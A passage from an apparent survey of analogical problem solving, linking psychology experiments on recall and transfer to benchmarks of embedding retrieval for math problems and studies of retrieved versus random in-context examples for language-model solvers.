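In one original story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives the hunter some feathers, and the hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the analogous version, a small country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed it. A third version keeps a bird and a hunter but changes what causes what. The bird gives away its feathers first, and the hunter later shoots it with an arrow that carries them.

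Separate groups of students rated pairs of the stories from 1 to 5. One group rated soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other, and another rated overall similarity.

| Match between new and original story | Original recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same causal structure | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Different characters, same causal structure (analogy) | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
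| Similar characters, different causal structure | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Different characters, different causal structure | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Changing the characters cut recall from 56 to 12 percent, while changing the causal structure cut it only to 53 percent. Soundness fell more when the causal structure changed than when the characters did. Across all the pairs, soundness and recall were practically uncorrelated.

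Structure did have some effect on recall in the first experiment. Students recalled 44 percent of the original stories when given analogies and 25 percent when given stories that shared only individual events. They recalled 78 percent when given stories with similar characters and events. The students had also stored the structure, since in a fourth experiment they could use it to tell possible matches apart when asked to choose between them.

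The similarity ratings followed soundness much more closely than recall, presumably because the raters had both stories in front of them. Training an embedding model on human ratings of text pairs, as with Sentence-BERT's regression objective, may therefore reward shared structure to some extent. But the encoder has to produce each vector from one text alone, without the comparison that lets a human rater see the structure.

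Surface similarity also misleads people in mathematics. Gentner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ross taught six principles of probability, each with its own story, such as one about a drunk and a set of keys. Students did better when a test problem resembled the story for the right principle than when it resembled none of the stories, and worse when it resembled the story for a wrong one. The average-speed problem resembles the trains query in the same misleading way.

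### Experts and novices

Knowledge of a subject changes which problems look alike. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Participants could not use pencil and paper. Both groups averaged between eight and nine piles.

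All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved by conservation of energy, and six paired two that required Newton's second law. The doctoral students took longer (45 seconds per problem, compared with 30), perhaps because they had to work out the method before sorting by it.

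Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the physical laws varied separately. One pair was identical except for the question. An undergraduate sorted the problems by their objects and labelled two as energy problems because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor agreed with the researchers' classification on all but one problem. The professor had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the problems, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an expert sees at first glance.

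Sorting also differs from retrieval, because the sorter can see all the problems at once. Two other studies looked at what experts recall. In one by Novick, summarized by Gentner and colleagues, experts and novices in mathematics both often started with a problem that was only superficially similar, but the experts rejected it sooner. The other, by Goldwater and others, is cited in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026), and its results are more favorable to experts. People had to say what a floating balloon is like. Novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while expert geoscientists mostly named systems with the same mechanism, such as warm water rising in a cold sea.

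In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether pairs of mechanics problems would be solved similarly. Experts relied mainly on the underlying structure, but surface similarity still clearly hurt their performance.

### Adapting a procedure

Finding the right source and understanding how it corresponds to the target may still not be enough to solve the target. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, gave 75 students a worked solution to a problem about buying plants for a garden. The task is to find the smallest number of plants that leaves 2 over when divided into groups of 10, 4 or 5, and none over when divided into groups of 6. The solution finds the lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5, which is 20, and adds 2 to each of its multiples to get 22, 42 and so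 on. The first of these that is divisible by 6 is 42.

The target problem was about a marching band of between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, and rows of 5 leave nobody. The lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is now 24, and adding 1 to its multiples gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. Both 25 and 145 are divisible by 5, but 25 is too small, so the answer is 145.

Without a hint, 19 percent of students used this procedure successfully. Telling them to use the garden problem raised the figure to 35 percent, and explaining which concepts corresponded (for example, that band members are like plants) left it about the same, at 37 percent. Telling them which numbers corresponded raised it to 50 percent, with another 40 percent partly succeeding.

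Novick and Holyoak conclude that adaptation was a separate, major obstacle. Some students took multiples of 25 when they should have added 1 to multiples of 24, and others kept doubling and wrote 24, 48, 96. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the failures, because in a pilot study 9 of 11 students who had failed to transfer the procedure could still recall it. In a second experiment, students reviewed the garden solution for four minutes shortly before starting, but 32 percent of those told which numbers corresponded still failed to transfer the procedure to either of two new problems.

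Transfer had no reliable effect on accuracy in the first experiment. About 60 percent of students solved the band problem, whatever help they had received. They had 15 minutes, which was long enough to find the answer by a slower method such as checking multiples of 12. The taught procedure mainly saved time. Students who solved the problem with it took 6.2 minutes on average, compared with 8.8 minutes for those who used other methods. The second experiment cut the limit to 7 minutes. In that experiment, students told the matching numbers transferred the procedure more often than students told the matching concepts, and they also got more answers right, averaging 1.09 out of 2 compared with 0.76.

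How well people adapted a solution depended on their mathematical knowledge. Scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, predicted transfer, but scores on a general test of verbal analogies did not. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) argues from this experiment and the radiation problem that people need knowledge of a subject both to notice an analogy and to apply it.

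### Comparing two examples

People transfer a method to new problems more readily after comparing two problems that use it. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that having readers summarize a single story, or stating its principle for them, did little to improve transfer. Reading two analogous stories worked better, because readers could form a schema, a general description of the method without the details of either story. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

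Novick and Holyoak found that transfer was more common among students with better schemas. After the band problem, they asked students to describe what its solution had in common with the garden solution, and later gave them a harder problem about counting seashells. At least partial transfer occurred in 20 percent of students who gave a poor description, 57 percent of those who gave an intermediate one and 77 percent of those who gave a good one. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for SAT mathematics scores to account for better students doing well at both tasks.

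### What carries over to a separate retriever and solver

A language model with a retrieved example in its prompt is in much the same position as a student who has received the hint. It does not have to recall the example, so the students' failure to think of the military story is not evidence that the model will fail in a similar way. The retriever has to find a relevant example, which is the harder task that students faced without the hint. The experiments on recall suggest that the retriever may favour shared characters and objects over shared structure, but how strongly it does so depends on the embedding model's training and cannot be predicted from these experiments.

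A physicist's knowledge can help both to recall a suitable problem and to use it, but when a pipeline separates retrieval from solving, a better solver does not raise p unless it also writes the search query or reranks the results. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) modelled human recall in two stages. The first stage of their program, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), selects candidates using little computation, and the second compares their structure. Embedding search followed by a reranker has a similar design, and it too can miss a good analogy in the first stage.

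The work on comparison suggests giving the language model two examples that share a method but have different stories. A retriever that ranks by surface similarity would rarely supply such a pair. It is also uncertain whether the model would benefit, since the students formed their schemas by studying the examples, and a model's weights do not change when it reads a prompt.

Novick and Holyoak's results suggest that a solver that is better at mathematics should adapt an example more successfully. It is also more likely to have a workable method already, so an example could change its method without making it more accurate, as happened with the band problem under the 15-minute limit. Researchers who record only final answers would miss that change.

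The human percentages do not carry over to language models. The students in the first word-problem experiment had to work from memory, while a model has the whole worked solution available as it writes. The radiation problem is also so well known that its solution is probably in a current model's training data.

Models may use examples differently from people. Liu and colleagues asked 140 people and seven language models to invent product features, sometimes by borrowing a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus when designing a backpack. People tended to borrow surface features, while the models tended to borrow structure and function. This difference may not carry over to mathematics, because a product idea can succeed without preserving any particular relation, while a mathematical method fails if one necessary step does not fit. Testing solvers on mathematics requires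 examples that vary topic and method separately, as in a fine-tuning study that compares shared topic with shared approach.

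## Tests of whether embeddings find problems with the same method

Researchers can estimate p, the chance that a retrieved example shares the new problem's method, without running a solver. They need a store of problems, a set of queries and, for each query, a list of the stored problems that count as correct. They then run the retriever and check how high the correct problems rank. Drawing up the list is the hardest part, because problems can be related in several ways and nobody can compare a hundred thousand of them with each query by hand.

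### Scoring a ranked list

Recall@k is the fraction of the correct problems that appear in a retriever's top k results. If each query has one correct problem, this is the percentage of queries for which that problem is in the top k. Suppose that only the pump problem is correct for the trains query, and that a retriever ranks the average-speed problem first, a problem about train fares second and the pump problem third. For this query, Recall@1 is 0 and Recall@5 is 1.

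The measure nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the order within the top ten. It adds up

gain / log₂(rank + 1)

over the first ten results and divides the total by the highest total that any ordering could reach. With a gain of 1 for the pump problem and 0 for the others, the ranking above earns 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.5. The best ordering would earn 1 / log₂ 2 = 1, so nDCG@10 is 0.5.

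Some tests use graded ratings instead. Suppose a judge rates the pump problem 5, the average-speed problem 3 and the fares problem 0, and a rating of r gives a gain of 2ʳ − 1, so the gains are 31, 7 and 0. The same ranking scores 7 + 31/2 = 22.5, and the highest possible score is 31 + 7/log₂ 3 = 35.4. Its nDCG@10 is the ratio of the two, 0.64, even though its first result has the wrong method. An nDCG@10 of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64 percent of the results are right.

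### The same problem in other words

MathNet is a collection of 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries, with official solutions. In *MATHNET*, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of similarity between problems. Invariance means that two problems are strictly equivalent and differ only in notation or setting. Resonance means that different problems can be solved with the same idea, lemma or proof strategy. Affinity means only that they belong to the same area. For the trains query, the pump problem with a 300-litre tank shows invariance, because the equation is the same. The version with a 450-litre tank shows resonance, and the average-speed problem shows affinity.

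Invariance is easy to confuse with resonance. Wen and colleagues give 4ˣ + 6ˣ = 9ˣ and (2/3)ˣ + (3/2)ˣ = 5/2 as an example of invariance, but the two equations have different solutions. Dividing the first by 6ˣ gives (2/3)ˣ + 1 = (3/2)ˣ, which is not equivalent to the second. The pair is an example of resonance because the same method solves both equations, with the substitution t = (3/2)ˣ turning each into a quadratic.

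The retrieval test, MathNet-Retrieve, covers only invariance. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, rewrote about 15,000 problems at three levels of difficulty. One original problem is to find all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, either d + 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime. The easy version changes the letters and swaps the two conditions. The medium version writes divisibility as a congruence and replaces "is prime" with "has exactly two divisors". In the hard version, a theatre manager arranges n seats into a grid, and adding one to any possible row length gives either a prime number or another possible row length.

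The same model wrote hard negatives, in which a small change such as a flipped sign or a new exponent calls for a different method. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 checked whether the pairs were equivalent, and Wen and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two agreed. For every query, the problems in a single corpus of 117,088 originals and variants are ranked by the cosine similarity of their statements to the query.

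| Embedding model | Easy: Recall@1 / @10 | Medium: Recall@1 / @10 | Hard: Recall@1 / @10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 6.75 / 91.07 | 1.26 / 65.52 | 0.00 / 5.73 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 6.79 / 86.93 | 1.63 / 81.88 | 0.00 / 15.60 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.76 / 92.13 | 2.91 / 87.22 | 0.01 / 36.87 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 11.36 / 96.93 | 2.46 / 91.63 | 0.01 / 53.67 |

On the easy tier, the Recall@10 of all-mpnet-base-v2, a small model in the style of Sentence-BERT, is within six points of that of Google's gemini-embedding-001. On the hard tier, where almost none of the original wording remains, Google's model finds the right problem about nine times as often. Newer embedding models have therefore improved most where the wording gives little help, but even the best of them leaves the hard version out of the top ten for nearly half of the queries.

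These figures measure how well a search finds disguised near-duplicates, since an equivalent problem has the same answer or one that converts directly into it. They do not set an upper limit on p, because a stored problem with the same method may be worded much like the query and be easy to find. It may also share neither the query's wording nor its equation. Wen and colleagues also had experts pair 35 problems by resonance, but used those pairs to test solvers.

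### Why the right problem so rarely ranks first

The Recall@1 figures are very low, in large part because of the test's design. The easy, medium and hard versions of a problem are all in the same corpus, and only one text can rank first. When the hard version is the target, the easy version counts as a wrong answer, although both are equivalent to the query. A model's three Recall@1 figures can therefore add up to at most 100 percent, and their average cannot exceed 33.3 percent.

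Qwen3-Embedding-4B has the best average, 5.89 percent. Its three figures add up to 17.68, so one of the correct versions ranked first for about 18 percent of queries. For the other 82 percent, the top-ranked text may often have been a hard negative, because an equation with one flipped sign is closer in wording to the original than a version with new letters and a new order.

The top result may also have been the query itself. Wen and colleagues do not say whether they removed each query's own text from the corpus. If they left it in, it would usually rank first, and Recall@1 would be of very little use for judging the models. The jump between Recall@1 and Recall@5, from 6.75 to 82.47 percent for all-mpnet-base-v2 on the easy tier, would fit this explanation. But three hard negatives at the top of the list would produce a similar jump.

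Crowding also affects Recall@5 on the hard tier, where gemini-embedding-001 scores 9.31 percent. The easy version, the medium version and three hard negatives are all closer to the query in wording than the hard version is. A retriever that ranked those five texts first and the hard version sixth, above every unrelated problem in the corpus, would still get no credit under Recall@5. Recall@10 is therefore the most informative measure for that tier.

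Few real stores of solved problems contain several rewordings of the same problem alongside near-misses written to mislead. But any near-misses that did occur would worsen the results of a pipeline that retrieves only one or two examples.

### Ranking problems by mathematical relevance

In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) tested looser relations between problems than equivalence. They collected 283,000 problems with solutions, mostly at high-school and olympiad level, from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) forum, official competitions and an existing dataset. They then used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to assign each problem topics from a tree with about 17,100 entries and to summarize the core idea of its solution in at most 30 words.

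Georgiev and colleagues counted two problems as related by topic if their topics were close together in the tree, and as related by solution if their summaries shared enough words. For each of 1,000 queries, they drew 50 candidates related only by topic, 50 related only by solution and 50 related by both.

GPT-OSS-120B also acted as the judge. It read the query and two candidates, all with their solutions, and chose the candidate that was more mathematically relevant to the query. Comparing every pair among 150 candidates would take 11,175 judgements per query. Georgiev and colleagues instead ran a tournament on the Swiss system, which chess organizers use. In each of 20 rounds, a candidate meets an opponent with a similar number of wins, so the judge makes about 1,500 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives every candidate i a strength πᵢ such that

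P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A candidate three times as strong as another should win three out of four comparisons between them. Georgiev and colleagues rescaled the strengths to a range of 0 to 5 and used them as the ratings for nDCG@10.

Two of the researchers, both with experience of mathematical olympiads, judged 200 pairs of candidates. The model agreed with them 78 percent of the time, counting a tie on one side as half. The two researchers agreed with each other 75 percent of the time on the 20 pairs they both judged. The model's judgements therefore seem about as reliable as one person's, although 20 pairs is a very small sample. The model's agreement with the researchers rose to 86 percent for candidates at least 50 places apart in the final ranking, so its errors are mostly between candidates ranked close together.

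The ratings depend on topic as well as method. In the final rankings, candidates related by both topic and solution ranked highest, and those related only by solution ranked only slightly above those related only by topic. A retriever can therefore get much of its score by recognizing the mathematical topic.

The task is also easier than a real search because the retriever only has to order 150 problems already related to the query, without first finding them among 283,000. Every query also needed at least 50 candidates of each kind, which excluded unusual problems with few similar ones. A solver might most need an example for these unusual problems, but a store is least likely to have one.

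Georgiev and colleagues scored each system in three settings: with problem statements alone, with solutions added to the stored texts, and with solutions added to both the stored texts and the query. The second is their main setting because it matches a solver that has a store of solved problems and faces a new one.

| System | Statements only | Solutions in stored texts | Solutions on both sides |
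|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.416 | 0.357 | 0.429 |
| BM25 | 0.426 | 0.416 | 0.437 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.617 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| RaDeR-7B | 0.671 | 0.690 | 0.738 |
| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | 0.685 | 0.710 | 0.795 |

BERT without similarity training does worse than word matching in all three settings, as expected from the low scores Reimers and Gurevych found for its raw vectors. Modern embedding models do far better than both. Most systems do worse when more of the content is in symbols. For example, ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B scores 0.744 in geometry and 0.738 in combinatorics, but 0.689 in algebra and 0.682 in calculus.

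### Training on reasoning data

ReasonEmbed, RaDeR and ReasonIR are families of embedding models trained on material that requires reasoning, such as mathematics and science. This training appears to raise scores substantially. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B scores 0.710 in the main setting, against 0.611 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size. The best general-purpose model that Georgiev and colleagues tested, Octen-8B, scores 0.636.

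Training on reasoning data is not enough without a strong underlying language model. A version of ReasonEmbed built on Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen3 uses the same training recipe and is about the same size, but scores 0.664. ReasonIR-8B, which also starts from a Llama model, scores 0.507, well below the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

A builder can't reliably choose a model from general leaderboards. Of the systems compared, Microsoft's Harrier-27b had the highest retrieval score on the multilingual version of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, but it scored only 0.608 on the mathematics problems, behind several models with lower MTEB scores. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.82 across all models with both scores, but 0.73 for models released since 2025.

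Comparing the query and each candidate jointly improved little on the best embedding. A 32-billion-parameter reranker from the ReasonEmbed developers, combined with a model that rewrites the query, reached the top score of 0.741. This combination took 117 seconds per query on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 1.75 seconds for ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B. The embedding model would be even faster in practice, because its 1.75 seconds include embedding all 150 candidates, which can be done in advance.

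### Adding solutions to the stored text

Adding solutions to the stored texts raised ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B's score from 0.685 to 0.710 but lowered BERT's from 0.416 to 0.357. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger systems' ability to represent the added content. The method is explicit in a solution but only implied in a problem statement. If an encoder has learned to represent the likely method of an unsolved problem, adding the solution to the stored text brings its vector closer to the query's.

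A weak encoder makes no such connection. The solution probably fills its vector with features of solution text, such as algebraic steps and words like "therefore", that nothing in the query matches. BERT's results support this explanation, because its score rises again to 0.429 when the query has a solution too. BERT can therefore use something in the solutions when both of the texts being compared include one.

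The strong systems also gain most when both the query and the candidate problems include solutions, and ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B reaches 0.795 in this setting. For a new problem, this result mainly indicates how much adding a good draft solution to the query could help. The judge also read the solutions, which may favour any retriever that uses them.

Rewriting the query brings part of the benefit. When a model rewrote the query first, ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.710 to 0.738 if only the stored texts had solutions. The score fell from 0.685 to 0.659 if the stored texts had none, presumably because the rewritten query then resembled the stored texts less.

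### Searching for rephrased duplicates

Georgiev and colleagues also repeated the search for equivalent problems in a collection with no deliberately written near-misses. GPT-OSS-120B rephrased each of the 1,000 queries, changing variables, story and notation where it could. Each embedding model then had to find the rephrased version of each query among 71,000 documents.

ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B ranked the duplicate first for 45.4 percent of queries. The duplicate's median rank was 2 with this model, 436 with BM25 and 6,047 with BERT. Gemini-embedding-001 ranked the duplicate first for 34.1 percent of queries, far more often than it ranked a correct version first on MathNet-Retrieve. This suggests that crowding caused much of the low Recall@1 on MathNet-Retrieve, although the rephrasings may differ in difficulty.

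Systems that ranked problems better by relevance also tended to find duplicates better, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But Gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-4B have nearly the same relevance scores, 0.616 and 0.615, while their median ranks for duplicates are 3 and 19. A test of equivalence can therefore separate two models that are equally good at finding related problems. Gemini-embedding-001 also did better on MathNet-Retrieve's hard tier, where a Google language model had written the paraphrases. Here it leads on text from an OpenAI model, which makes it less likely that it merely benefited from a familiar style.

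### Problems with the same technique or theorem

BRIGHT, the benchmark from which Wikum and colleagues took their mathematics and programming collections, comes closer to testing for a shared method. It has 1,384 queries in 12 collections. In three of these, the targets are solved problems, and a solved problem counts as correct if it uses the same technique (AoPS), theorem (TheoremQA) or algorithm (LeetCode) as the query. Most of the other queries are StackExchange questions, and their correct documents are passages from web pages that the answers link to.

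Early embedding models did barely better than word matching. On the *BRIGHT* leaderboard, which Su, Yen and colleagues maintain, a model from the Sentence-BERT family has an average nDCG@10 of 14.9 out of 100, and BM25, a word-matching method, has 14.5. The highest score for an embedding model used alone is 27.2, by ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding.

Having a language model reason about the query before the search helps BM25 more than it helps the older embedding model. With reasoning written by GPT-4, BM25's score rises to 27.0 and the Sentence-BERT model's to 17.7. The top entry in June 2025 scored 40.3. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports that the highest score was about 46 on August 31, 2025, and that leading systems commonly use language models to expand the query or rerank the results.

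These averages are a poor measure of whether embeddings find problems with the same method, because the three collections of solved problems make up only a quarter of the benchmark. ReasonIR-8B averages 24.4. In a table published by the developer group gomate-community, it scores 35.0 on LeetCode and 31.9 on the TheoremQA questions, but only 14.7 on AoPS, where the task is to find olympiad problems that use the same technique.

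Low scores on BRIGHT may partly reflect missing labels. The benchmark counts a retrieved problem as a mistake if nobody has marked it as correct for the query, even if it uses the right technique. Georgiev and colleagues rated every candidate to avoid this. The share of retrieved olympiad problems with a useful method may therefore be higher than the AoPS score suggests.

BRIGHT was still in use in September 2026, for example in *QReason* (2026), a study of reranking. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes an extended version, BRIGHT-Pro, that keeps only the StackExchange part. It excludes the coding and theorem collections on the grounds that they depend too much on specialized syntax and formal logic to test general reasoning. This suits a general test, but the excluded collections are the ones that matter most for retrieving solved problems.

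### When similar wording points to the wrong method

The strongest test of surface similarity comes from competitive programming, where a problem usually presents an algorithmic task as a story. *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney) has 402 multiple-choice questions, built from problems that human experts had labelled with specific algorithms. Each question gives a reference problem and four options. The correct option is the problem with the least similar text among those with exactly the same algorithm labels as the reference. The other three share no labels with the reference but closely resemble it in wording.

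In one question, the reference problem is about friends who live along a number line and may each move one step. A distractor is also about friends along a straight road, but it needs a binary search. The correct option is about cats playing a game with coloured ribbons, and it can be solved with the same greedy strategy as the reference.

Li and Mooney ranked the options by similarity to the reference, using BM25 and seven neural models. BM25 picked the correct option in 12.7 percent of questions, and the neural models did so in 6.7 to 21.6 percent, all below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

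Li and Mooney deliberately reversed the usual relation between wording and method, so these figures do not estimate p for an ordinary store, where problems with similar wording may often share a method. The experiment does show that when wording and method conflict, these models mostly match problems by wording. The models tested are all older than the embedding models of 2026 and do not include ReasonEmbed or RaDeR.

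The same methods did better when they compared expert solutions instead of problem statements, scoring between 32.6 and 42.8 percent. Since a new problem has no expert solution, Li and Mooney asked a language model to attempt the reference and all four options, then compared the attempts. When the attempts were in plain English, BM25 answered an average of 43.7 percent of questions correctly over seven language models, while the neural models averaged between 30.2 and 33.7 percent.

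Word matching probably works well here because an attempted solution often names its algorithm. A problem about friends and a problem about cats have few words in common, but the attempts at both may contain "greedy". This may also be why GPT-4's reasoning improved BM25's results on BRIGHT.

The attempts don't have to be correct to help. The smallest model that Li and Mooney tested, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 1.8 percent of the problems. When it chose among the options itself, it was right on 25.8 percent of questions using the statements and 31.3 percent using its own attempted programs. Larger models also chose better using attempts. The average over 12 language models rose from 45.1 percent with statements to 54.8 percent with attempts written in English.

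A problem's difficulty had no clear effect on how often the language models misjudged which option shared its algorithm. The kind of algorithm mattered more. The models easily recognized shortest-path problems, which tend to look alike, but often missed dynamic programming and the fast Fourier transform, which programmers use in very different settings. If retrievers have the same weakness, p will be lowest for the methods that apply most widely.

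## Comparisons of retrieved, random, fixed and self-generated examples

A retriever that ranks the right problem first is useful only if the solver then does better. To test this, researchers keep the solver and the test questions fixed and change only the examples. The alternatives to retrieval are a random draw from the store, a fixed set for every question, examples that the solver writes itself, and no examples at all. Most of these comparisons date from 2021 to 2024 and used models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Newer models have since surpassed these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

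### Nearest neighbours for GPT-3

GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave it five randomly chosen sets of examples for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and its accuracy ranged from 86.9 to 95.8 percent. Their method, KATE, instead embeds every training item with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and puts the nearest neighbours of the test item in the prompt. In a first trial on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46 percent correctly with the ten nearest neighbours and 31 percent with the ten farthest.

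The full comparison covered five datasets. In the table, "Trained RoBERTa" is RoBERTa further trained on sentence pairs, much as Sentence-BERT was. The last column shows results without GPT-3, using the neighbours' answer as the prediction. BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, and a score of 100 means identical wording.

| Task | Examples | Random | Nearest, RoBERTa | Nearest, trained RoBERTa | Neighbours' answer alone |
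|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (accuracy) | 3 | 87.95 | 91.99 | 90.20 | 50.20 |
| Describing a table in words (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 14.1 |
| Natural Questions (exact answers) | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| Web Questions (exact answers) | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA (exact answers) | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

Retrieval beat random selection in every comparison except TriviaQA with the original RoBERTa. The low scores in the last column show that GPT-3 did more than repeat the answers in the retrieved examples. On Natural Questions, KATE also improved as the store grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, while random selection stayed about the same.

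None of these tasks needs multi-step reasoning, and a retrieved example can help with a factual question just by mentioning the right fact. In one test, GPT-3 was asked which city Zeus was the patron god of. With a retrieved example that mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia, it gave the expected answer, "Olympia". With random examples, it answered "Athens". The pump problem contains no such fact for the trains query, only a procedure. Even so, later researchers adopted nearest-neighbour selection for mathematics.

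### Similar examples repeat similar errors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, compared retrieved and random examples on arithmetic word problems. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They assumed that a user has a set of questions but no worked solutions, so they had the model write the solutions by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, and they kept its reasoning whether right or wrong. For each test question, they then used Sentence-BERT to find the eight most similar other questions, or drew eight at random.

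The MultiArith experiment used a set of 600 short word problems. The experiments on GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra, with four examples instead of eight) drew on training sets with human-written solutions.

| Examples | MultiArith, model's own solutions | GSM8K, human solutions | AQuA, human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 40.7 | 33.5 |
| Fixed, written by hand | 91.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 |
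| Random | 86.2 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| Retrieved | 82.8 | 48.0 | 39.7 |

Retrieval scored highest when the examples had human-written solutions, although its lead over random selection was about five of 1,319 questions on GSM8K and nine of 254 on AQuA. When the model wrote the solutions itself, retrieval scored lower than random selection.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in the stored solutions. In one test question, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The correct answer, the time for the remaining potatoes, is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The retrieved examples were about the same chef with other numbers and called for exactly the same method, but their stored solutions wrongly included the time for the potatoes already cooked. GPT-3 followed them and answered 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135. With random examples about photo albums and restaurant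 bills, it answered 63.

The error counts support this explanation. Without examples, GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 questions wrong. It still failed on 33 of those with random examples and on 60 with retrieved ones. The overall accuracies imply that, on the other 472 questions, it made about 50 errors with random examples and about 43 with retrieved ones. Retrieval therefore did worse than random selection only on questions that the model had already got wrong, where its solutions to similar questions were probably wrong too. The table is weaker evidence, because the three datasets differ in more than who wrote the solutions.

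GPT-3 was clearly using the content of the examples. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the reasoning among the hand-written examples, accuracy on MultiArith fell from 91.7 to 43.8 percent, and shuffling the final answers cut it to 17.0 percent. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification. If GPT-3 had used the examples only to recognize a familiar task, shuffling the reasoning should not have lowered its accuracy so much.

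### Clustering for diversity

The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues sorted the MultiArith questions into eight clusters by their Sentence-BERT embeddings, and in one cluster the model's zero-shot answers were wrong 52.3 percent of the time. Retrieval for a question from that cluster would return mostly neighbours from the same cluster, many with wrong solutions.

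Their remedy, Auto-CoT, takes one question from each cluster, so a troublesome cluster can supply at most one of the eight examples. It starts with the questions nearest the centre of the cluster and skips any with more than 60 tokens or a solution of more than five steps. Auto-CoT scored 92.0 percent on MultiArith, 47.9 on GSM8K and 36.5 on AQuA, slightly higher than prompting with hand-written examples on all three.

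Auto-CoT automatically writes one fixed set of examples for all test questions instead of retrieving examples for each one. When the stored examples had human-written solutions, retrieval did as well as Auto-CoT on GSM8K (48.0) and better on AQuA (39.7).

Diversity only partly explains Auto-CoT's success. The limits on length also helped, reducing the average number of wrong solutions among the eight MultiArith examples from 1.3 to 0.3. Diversity does seem to protect against the errors that remain. Auto-CoT's accuracy did not fall significantly even when half of the examples were wrong, while examples drawn from the test question's own cluster lowered accuracy more as errors increased.

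Current models rarely fail on questions about potatoes, but the same failure can occur wherever a model fills the store with its own unchecked solutions. The risk is greatest on problems that are hard for the model, which are also the ones where a user would most want examples.

### Solved problems against textbook passages

In their physics study, Ding and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 passages from a school textbook with definitions and formulas for the relevant topic. The model answered 49.3 percent of sub-questions correctly, the same as zero-shot, but accuracy rose from 50.3 to 58.0 percent on heat and fell from 50.7 to 46.0 percent on kinematics.

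One similar solved problem looks far more useful than the textbook, with an overall score of 73.2 percent, but the comparison is unfair because the model got a second attempt only when it was given solved problems.

Ding and colleagues did not try random examples, so it is unclear how much the similarity mattered. In one of their cases, an 8-tonne car moves at constant speed against a resistance of 0.2 times its weight. Without an example, GPT-3.5 confused the weight with the resistance. The retrieved problem asks only for the weight of a 2,500-kilogram car, and its solution multiplies the mass by 10 newtons per kilogram. With this example, GPT-3.5 correctly found a weight of 80 kilonewtons and a resistance of 16 kilonewtons. Many other mechanics problems would have shown the same formula.

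The example may also have made GPT-3.5 more reliable in general. Ding and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes failed more than seven questions in a row, however easy they were, but did so less often when the prompt included a similar problem.

### Examples that the model writes itself

Large models are trained on many solved problems, so in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) used no separate store of examples. In their method, analogical prompting, they prompt the model to recall three to five problems that are relevant to the new one but distinct from each other, solve each, and then solve the new problem, all in one response.

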